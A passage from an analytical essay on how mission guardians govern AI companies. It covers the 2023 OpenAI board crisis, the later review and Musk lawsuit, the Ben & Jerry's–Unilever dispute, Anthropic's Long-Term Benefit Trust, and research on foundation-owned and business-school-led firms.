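| Morning of November 17, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Helen Toner | 4 of 6 |
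| After Altman's return | None | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor | 2 of 3 |
| March 2024 | Altman | D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Summers, Taylor | 4 of 7 |

The three employees on the 2023 board were all co-founders. Brockman was its chairman, and Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The three outside directors held no shares in OpenAI. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

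Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he explains that this had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. With six directors remaining, removing Altman took four votes instead of the five needed on a board of eight.

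The vacancies made a dismissal possible, but only if all four of the other directors agreed, because Altman and Brockman could be expected to vote against it. One of the four was Sutskever, who reported to Altman and had spent eight years building the company with him. If Sutskever changed his mind, the outside directors would lose their only ally among the founders.

### The evidence against Altman

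Most of the complaints were about honesty. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the directors not being told things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events", resistance to oversight, and senior managers bringing concerns to the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

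Altman and Toner had also quarrelled. In October 2023 Toner co-authored a paper that praised Anthropic and argued that the release of ChatGPT had led competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to a Bloomberg report cited in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and at one point supported her removal, but within weeks he and Toner were on the same side.

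After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, they asked him for supporting evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives, and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the outside directors, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a second memo criticizing Brockman.

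Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also relied on her for claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, and did not check them with anyone else. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it "didn't occur" to him. The memo suggested several people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up.

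The weakest part of the memo concerned safety. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's safety review board. He admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had thought he knew, but his knowledge was second-hand. He had not changed his view of the episode, though he now regarded such knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

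Sutskever's secrecy and his failure to check the evidence were connected, because directors can hardly question a dozen managers about a chief executive without the chief executive hearing of it. His fear may have been justified, but as a result the board went into a public fight with evidence that had come largely through one person.

### From Friday to Tuesday

At noon on November 17, 2023, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he was no longer chief executive or a director. The board made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned in protest. Microsoft heard the news moments before the public did.

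The board's statement, which OpenAI (2023) published that day, gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had made it harder for the directors to do their job and that they had lost confidence in him. The statement gave no example, so employees who had worked with him for years could not judge whether the problem was serious. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the board was receiving reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

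Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, but Fried and Reiter report that it pressed hard in private for Altman's return. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's senior managers also pressed for his return. At a meeting with the directors, the managers argued that the company would collapse without Altman, and that its collapse could not be consistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it could be. Sutskever later said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but that his own answer at that point was "definitely" no.

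The directors also considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. This was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values in order to avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said that he was very unhappy with the idea, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that none of the other directors opposed it. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The directors also had only days to act, which was too little time to arrange a merger with a rival, a process that takes months.

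Murati was not a dependable replacement for Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that during his brief absence Altman texted her to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman had been the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, joined by colleagues.

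On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back.

D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Summers, a former U.S. Treasury secretary, joined the board. Shear said that this outcome had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

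The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and the new directors agreed to commission an independent review of what had happened. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, less than four months later.

### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings the following March. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the decision to remove him to a breakdown in trust, rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

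They also criticized how the directors had handled the dismissal. The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the business. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor said the review had also found that the directors acted in good faith.

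OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence behind these conclusions. The two people who commissioned it had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, and they had an interest in a stable company. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge. The summary is more persuasive because it includes a finding unwelcome to Altman's side, that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. This means the directors believed he had not been candid.

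The finding that safety was not the cause agrees with Toner's account. She wrote that November that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow down its work. But for a board that guards a mission, losing trust in the chief executive is already a problem for the mission, because directors who cannot rely on what he tells them cannot know whether he is following it on safety or anything else. Schizer testified that if Altman had released a model without the required safety review and misled others about it, a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be harmless. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

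### Musk v. OpenAI

Much of the evidence about that November became public because Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich its insiders. He sought their removal and $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit. A three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

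Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which makes his criticism more credible in one respect, since he had a lot to lose if the lawsuit damaged the company. But he and Murati had both founded rival companies by then, which gave them some reason to think badly of Altman.

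Altman denied the accusations. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings", but said "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to or misled them, Altman answered that he did not know what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice).

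The four witnesses against Altman were not fully independent. Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati, and the outside directors got much of theirs from Sutskever. If Murati had misunderstood an event, all of them might have repeated her mistake. But they also testified to things they had experienced themselves, and those accounts are harder to discount. The directors probably had good reason to distrust what Altman told them. It is much less clear whether they had good enough reason to dismiss him without first confronting him or asking more people.

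The verdict did not settle this because, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury did not rule on the merits. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as well as a related claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said there was plenty of evidence for the jury's finding.

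The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also did not decide whether Altman had deceived the board or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him. Those two questions came up only in the evidence and were never claims in the lawsuit. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk presented the dismissal as a sign that the old board had noticed the same deception he was complaining of.

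### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation is that OpenAI had chosen suitable directors, who then lacked information, allies and a plan. Aprill and colleagues defend the directors, arguing that they had a duty to act if they could not tell whether Altman was running the company for its charitable purpose. The directors also risked an enormous amount of other people's money and their own seats over a matter of principle, which sceptics say guardians never do. But they prepared badly, as the review noted.

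A harsher explanation is that they were the wrong people for the job. IMD, a Swiss business school, published a commentary that week describing "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. Sutskever partly agreed, testifying that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about losing Altman. He misjudged them badly despite working with them every day, and the outside directors, who visited the office much less often, were in a worse position to correct the mistake.

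This criticism is useful in practice because selectors can look for people with experience of boards. A single director who had previously helped to replace a chief executive might have insisted on telling Microsoft first. But a board also needs knowledge of AI safety, and OpenAI's board became short of it in 2023 when more experienced directors joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she was concerned because the directors who arrived after the crisis did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

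The most pessimistic explanation is that no board could have withstood the staff and the investors together. The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued soon afterwards, in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), that in the long term even the most creative corporate structures cannot replace public regulation of catastrophic risks. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. They also suggested that the employees' letter would have meant more if the signatories had not had valuable shares to sell.

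A small calculation shows why Microsoft's offer was so effective. Suppose the directors think that OpenAI is worth 100 to the mission under a new chief executive and 50 under Altman, and that the staff doing the same work at Microsoft, with no guardians, would be worth 10. Let q be the chance that the staff leave if the directors stand firm. Standing firm is then worth 100(1 − q) + 10q, or 100 − 90q, which is better than keeping Altman only if q is below about 56%. Nine in ten employees were threatening to leave and had jobs waiting for them, so the directors might have put q at 90%, which would make standing firm worth only 19.

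The numbers are invented, but they help explain Toner's remark about destroying the company. If OpenAI's collapse had meant that nobody did the work, a director who thought the work dangerous might have valued the collapse at 60 instead of 10, and standing firm would have been better however likely the staff were to leave. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat more believable and meant that OpenAI's collapse would not slow the work.

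Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances a good deal without making success likely. If the board had given employees specific reasons on Friday, with Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Murati, the chief technology officer, both prepared to defend them in public, fewer people might have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and the threat to leave might never have become so credible. But Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than anyone and still signed the letter, which suggests that a better explanation might not have changed the result. Their signatures are limited evidence, however, because they signed on Monday, when the alternative was the loss of nearly the whole staff.

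### Whether the attempt defeated its own purpose

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors, like the guardians of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's before them, caused "double trouble". The directors nearly wiped out the investors and damaged the mission they were defending. Altman stayed, most of the directors lost their seats, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to found competitors. As a result, OpenAI may have become less safe. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have let any of this happen.

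They are right that the attempt failed, since the directors wanted a chief executive they could supervise and ended up with the same one in a stronger position. The rest of the verdict is less certain. The investors had a very bad weekend but suffered no lasting loss. The departures came months later and may have had other causes. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. The comparison also leaves out what would have happened if the board had done nothing. A director who distrusts the chief executive and stays quiet does no visible damage but does not protect the mission either.

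Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself, but had learned from experience not to rely on self-governance to withstand the pressure of profit. *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they thought Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety researchers "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance", and that they called on governments to regulate AI.

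This doesn't really answer the charge that the former directors made things worse, and because they lost, they have a reason to say that nobody could have won. But it points to a different fault in the structure. Fried and Reiter think the guardians had too much power for people who answered to nobody, whereas the former directors think they had too little power to do their job. Both views can be right, because the board was able to start a crisis but not to decide how it ended. Altman said on a podcast that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own kind (California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*).

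### What a board needs before it acts

A board that may one day have to dismiss a chief executive needs its own sources of information well before it suspects anything. In 2023 the directors depended on two executives who worked for the man the board was accusing. They would have been better placed with a law firm that worked for them alone and a standing right to interview staff in confidence, since annual interviews don't warn anyone that a dismissal is coming. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which helps somewhat, but someone still has to investigate the reports. Lawfare published a related recommendation that companies do more to insulate guardians from the ordinary hierarchy as well as from the profit motive. Sutskever's position shows why, since he had to supervise his own boss.

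The directors also need more votes than the minimum, and a successor who has agreed to serve and will not try to bring the old chief executive back. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, including Altman. A board can ask a possible successor in advance what they would do if most of the staff objected. It can also have an outsider ready, so the company does not depend on one of the old chief executive's colleagues.

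Employees and business partners need an explanation that they can assess. Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas complained in IAI's *We need to democratize AI* that four people had made a decision affecting everyone and had explained it only in the vaguest terms. Directors may have legal reasons to say little, and may want to protect people who spoke in confidence. But they could at least describe one or two serious incidents, say how they had checked them, and tell the largest partner a day earlier. Microsoft might still have opposed the dismissal, but the directors would have learned this while they could change their plan.

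Money matters as much as explanation. A board should know how many weeks the company can pay its staff and run its computers if the main investor stops cooperating, and whether employees' contracts or a promised share sale give them a reason to leave at once. If the company could last only a few days, the legal power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use, and the board should work on that problem first, for example by insisting on a cash reserve or a second supplier of computing power.

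Finally, dismissal is a bad first step when smaller ones are available. OpenAI's directors could have given Altman written reporting requirements, or commissioned the outside review before dismissing him instead of after. Either step would have been risky, because a warned chief executive has time to organize, and Altman had already tried to remove one of his critics. But either would also have produced evidence. If Altman had broken a clear written rule about informing the board, the directors could have told 770 employees exactly what he had done.

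## Deciding who can overrule the guardians

OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders in 2023, but employees and investors still forced them to reverse their most important decision within days. A company that appoints mission guardians can instead decide in advance who may overrule them, and how. If nobody can remove the guardians, they may act badly and stay in office, but if investors can remove them, they may avoid decisions that cost investors a lot of money, which are the ones the company most needs them to make.

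### Who pays for a guardian's mistakes

Most critics expect guardians to do too little under pressure from investors, suppliers, founders and employees. For example, investors who pay in instalments can withhold the next payment if they dislike a delay. Guardians often have no money or shareholder votes to resist with, and they may lose nothing personally by giving way.

Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but think guardians may also do too much, because other people pay for their decisions. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. Before 2000, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield controlled the ice cream company they had founded and were its largest shareholders. Suppose they owned 20% of it. A political campaign that cost the company $1 million would then have cost them $200,000, so they had a reason to ask whether it was worth that much to them. A guardian without shares doesn't have this reason,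 because the campaign would cost the guardian nothing.

Guardians who have no financial stake in the company have one less reason to abandon the mission, but also one less reason to be careful with other people's money.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Cohen and Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and first sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and potential buyers took an interest. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to share power with a board it would not control.

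Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for one of them to leave. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. The agreements let the mission evolve, provided it stayed consistent with the company's history. The charter called the mission "progressive" but "nonpartisan", and its listed priorities included sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone for cows.

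For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and contradict the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the guardians protected the mission at some cost to the owner and without a public fight.

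Anuradha Mittal, who also ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. Activists had been pressing the board for several years to end sales in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had the company announce that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The company said that sales in the territories were inconsistent with its values. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of their location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the territories while continuing to sell in Israel.

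Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the promise did not reflect its position, so the dispute became public on the day of the announcement.

Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger and a group of Unilever's shareholders each sued, and consumers organized boycotts. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

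Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, in Israel and the territories, for as long as he liked. He had been a licensee who depended on Ben & Jerry's for renewal, and now he owned the local business. The board sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed over her choices, and the board sued again in 2024.

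In 2025 Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted oversight. It then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two others, and required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes. Whatever the court decides, the guardians' independence proved less secure than it looked in 2000, because the owner managed to rewrite the bylaws.

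### How much two failures can show

Fried and Reiter see the boycott as the first case of "double trouble", in which guardians harm both investors and their own mission. They say OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

The boycott clearly harmed Unilever, but it is hard to say by how much. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales were direct responses to the boycott, which makes them better evidence of harm than the fall in market value and the chief executive's retirement that Fried and Reiter mention. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that month, and the news report Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity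 prices. The chief executive announced his retirement later, but by then he had also failed to buy part of the drug company GSK and had an activist investor on his board.

The claim that the guardians defeated their own purpose is stronger. They wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the territories, but it is now on sale there indefinitely. They got some money for causes they supported, which they might count as a partial success. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

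But Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was never part of the company's historical mission, and that a position on this conflict was hardly nonpartisan. If so, the guardians left their mission for a different one rather than pursuing it too hard. The remedy is to have someone who can rule on what the mission covers, which is a different role from protecting profits.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors in a sharp conflict between mission and profit, and they count two failures. Two failures in three cases are compatible with almost any underlying failure rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. The record looks milder when measured in years. By the end of 2026, the three companies had run such arrangements for roughly 30 years in total before or between crises, or about one crisis every 15 years. The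 two failures also differ a great deal. One board had limited powers over an ice cream brand, and the other had full control of an AI laboratory. These cases prove that guardians can do serious damage, but they don't show that guardians usually will.

Fried's best reply, which he gave to Gioino, is that people designing such a structure should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as its first members. The people who negotiated the deal in 2000 weren't thinking about a boycott in 2021, and no one can know who will sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2045.

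### When a power to overrule helps

Letting investors overrule the guardians is a good idea only if investors can tell justified interventions from unjustified ones and are willing to overrule only the unjustified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a justified intervention benefits the public by 100 and an unjustified one harms it by 80. If 70% of the guardians' interventions are justified and nobody can overrule them, the average benefit per intervention is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 80, or 46.

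Now suppose investors can overrule the guardians and stop 90% of the unjustified interventions, by removing or deterring them. Let s be the share of justified interventions that investors allow. The average value is then 70s − 2.4, which is more than 46 only if s is above about 69%. The power to overrule therefore makes the public better off only if investors accept most of the justified interventions that cost them money.

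The result changes if the guardians are right only half the time. An intervention is then worth 10 if investors can't overrule it and 50s − 4 if they can, where s is the share of justified interventions they allow. The power to overrule is therefore worth having if investors allow more than 28% of justified interventions. The better a company is at choosing its guardians, the less the public gains from letting investors overrule them. A company that is confident in its choices but still wants such a rule is protecting itself against worse choices later, or reassuring its investors.

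### Anthropic's investor removal power

Anthropic built this kind of insurance into its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped the company design the trust, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power the lawyers describe as "a kind of failsafe" and critics as a kill switch.

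The lawyers wrote that the majority required to overrule the trust would grow over time, because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful, but they gave no figure. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it was 75% of the votes until November 2025 and reportedly 85% after that. The count excluded the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The 75% rule was one of two ways to overrule the trust, and the other required majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock.

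Critics said this made the trust powerless. If stockholders can abolish it, they argued, trustees will never do anything that stockholders strongly dislike, even if nobody ever uses the rule. Some also took the company's refusal to publish the percentage as a sign that the number would look bad. The charter in force before the public offering gave investors another check, because certain matters could require either the vote of the director they elected or 61% of the directors. The trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%, so they might have needed a fifth vote.

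Fried and Reiter answer that investors would be unlikely to end the trust if humanity were really in danger, since few would want humanity harmed and the rest would fear public anger or government action. They expect investors to use this power mainly against guardians who are plainly unreasonable. Fried told Gioino that trustees could still push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

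This works if everyone can see which kind of case it is, but in a real dispute the investors and the trustees would probably disagree about that. Even investors unwilling to endanger anyone might find the trustees' evidence of danger unconvincing, because people with a lot of money at stake tend to doubt such evidence. In the calculation, s could therefore fall well below 69% without any investor acting in bad faith.

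The claim that the trust is powerless also depends on the percentage of votes required. Under an 85% rule, anyone with more than 15% of the votes can protect the trust. Fried and Reiter put each of the seven founders at slightly under 2% of the company in early 2026, or about 13% together. Some of the largest investors held nonvoting stock, so the founders' share of the votes was probably more than 15%. If so, the founders, voting together, could still have stopped investors from ending the trust.

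### The founders' votes after the offering

The public offering gave the founders their special share, with 50.1% of the general vote. Fried and Reiter had expected an offering to do the opposite, diluting the founders and making it harder for them to obstruct other investors. If ending the trust still took 85% of all votes and the special share counted, the other votes together would fall 35.1 percentage points short.

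The founders also own about a tenth of the company in ordinary voting shares. Because Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, the founders have about 15% of the ordinary votes, which matters if the special share does not count.

| If an 85% rule applied | Founders' votes | Everyone else's votes | What founders who wanted to end the trust would need |
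| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special share counts | About 57% | About 43% | About 65% of the other votes |
| Special share does not count | About 15% | About 85% | About 82% of the other votes |

If the special share did not count, outside shareholders could reach 85% only if nearly all of them voted the same way, and many small shareholders never vote. Either way, outside investors could not realistically end the trust without the founders.

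It is unclear whether the 85% rule survived the offering. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the power to overrule it has largely passed from investors to insiders. The headline of Gioino's June article, which described a mission that Wall Street could veto, no longer seems to fit.

Letting the founders overrule the trustees with the employees' agreement is probably good for the mission as long as the founders believe in it. They created the trust, and they are less likely than a fund manager to end it over one bad quarter. Needing the employees' agreement also guards against a founder who is merely annoyed. But the trustees' most important task may one day be to restrain the founders, one of whom is the chief executive. In that dispute, the founders could remove the trustees if the employees, who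 work for the founders, agreed.

It also weakens Fried and Reiter's case for the removal power. They argued that the power protects investors from reckless guardians, but it now does so only when the founders side with the investors.

The balance will change again if enough founders leave that their special share lapses, because the trust's share, as Lichtenberg notes, has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If removing trustees still took 85% of the votes, and those votes were spread among many public shareholders, the trustees would be almost as secure as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's once seemed, and none of the founders would have chosen them.

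### Companies that charities control

Many successful companies have had guardians for decades without a crisis. A charitable trust that supports a school for needy children holds about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey and can choose the company's whole board. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors of the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both bodies choose their own members, as the guardians of AI companies do.

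Fried and Reiter argue that these companies should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because their guardians want much the same thing as other shareholders. The Hershey trust needs dividends to run its school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give the business a stable basis and to fund medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and humanitarian work. It can do most of this only if the company makes money. OpenAI's mission, however, may require the company to give up a profitable product.

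Even guardians like these can come into conflict with other people's interests. In 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they might sell the chocolate company to diversify the trust's investments. The attorney general of Pennsylvania, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale would hurt the local community, and they dropped the plan. In a 2008 paper, the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that the company's share price rose by over 25% on news of the possible sale, after allowing for movements in the market, and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned it. By their estimate, blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust that paid for the school.

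Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for systematic research. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and three colleagues compared them with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary owners, which surprised many economists, since nobody on a foundation's board gets rich by supervising a company well. But founders usually give a business to a foundation after it has already succeeded, so that earlier success may explain some of the difference in survival.

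Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann then studied why such companies do well, using data on more than 100 of them from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's board is from the company's managers. Companies with more distance performed better. They argue that a foundation's board judges the business more objectively when it does not also run it.

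If this holds for AI companies, it favours Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter report that none of Anthropic's trustees sat on the company's board. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it oversees. But the study measured financial performance, and distance from the company may help a board recognise poor profits more than it helps it recognise a dangerous model. The accounts already show poor profits, whereas recognising a dangerous model requires knowing a good deal about what happens inside the company.

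### Courts, attorneys general and employees

Shareholders are one possible check on guardians, but at OpenAI they are a very weak one. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Microsoft held more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation, enough to block such a vote if each share carries one vote. Even a successful vote would achieve little, because the Foundation could immediately replace any removed director with someone who has the same views.

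A court can correct guardians only if someone has the right to sue them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues write that the company can sue to enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The minimum holding period may deter investors who would buy shares just to attack the trust. But neither the company nor these stockholders represent the public, which the mission is meant to benefit.

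These plaintiffs are also more likely to sue over too much caution than too little. Managers would be unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient with them. The trust's purpose includes stockholders' returns as well as the mission, so a trustee who ignored returns would give stockholders an argument. A founder who thought the trustees were too lax about safety might also sue, but would have less drastic ways to change the company's conduct.

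At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission. They showed some willingness to do so in 2025, when their objections helped keep the nonprofit in control. Fried and Reiter doubt that they will always have the will, staff or political strength to act. The Hershey case also suggests that an attorney general, who is elected by voters in one state, may defend local jobs even when this conflicts with the charity's purpose. The same conflict could arise at OpenAI, because its mission concerns all of humanity while its offices and many of its employees are in California.

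A neutral arbitrator could deal with the failure at Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians adopted a cause that may have been outside their mandate. An arbitrator did settle one part of that dispute in March 2024, finding that Unilever had reasonably refused the first two groups Mittal chose for donations. If the 2000 agreement had required arbitration of the boycott before anyone announced it, both sides might have avoided years of litigation. But arbitration suits a narrow mission better than a broad one. An arbitrator can decide whether a boycott fits a list of priorities about farming and philanthropy, but almost any decision about AI could be for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

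Employees are better informed than a judge or an attorney general, but their shares and their loyalty to managers make them a poor check on guardians who want to slow the company down. Anthropic's arrangement appears to use them sensibly in one respect, since their agreement is required but is not enough on its own.

A mandatory delay would help with most of these weaknesses. A company could adopt a rule that any vote to remove its guardians or cut their powers takes effect only after 60 days, and that the guardians may publish their side of the dispute at once. Investors or founders with a good case against reckless guardians would lose little by waiting, provided the guardians could not take irreversible steps in the meantime. If the dispute was really about a dangerous but lucrative model, regulators and the public would learn of it before the guardians were gone. Fried and Reiter hope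 that fear of public criticism will restrain investors, which can happen only if the public finds out in time.

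## Whether committed leaders decide differently under competition

Investors and founders can defeat a guardian's decision, and rivals can too if they sell what the guardian decided not to sell. If competition were strong enough, all surviving AI companies would behave alike whoever led them, and there would be little point in choosing leaders for their motives. There are too few AI companies to test this properly, but economists have studied thousands of ordinary companies to see whether it matters who leads them.

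### Managers who went to business school

Business schools have long taught that a manager's job is to serve shareholders. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) examines whether their graduates treat workers differently, comparing companies before and after a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without. The American data cover about 9,900 listed companies between 1980 and 2020, and the Danish data cover private-sector companies with more than five employees between 1995 and 2011.

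Within five years of the change, workers at the American companies earned 6% less than they would have if their pay had changed as it did at the other companies. The labour share, the part of a company's income that goes to its workers, fell by 5 percentage points. In Denmark, pay fell by 3% on the same comparison and the labour share by 3 percentage points. Output, investment and employment grew no faster under the new chief executives. Profits rose, largely because the companies paid their workers less.

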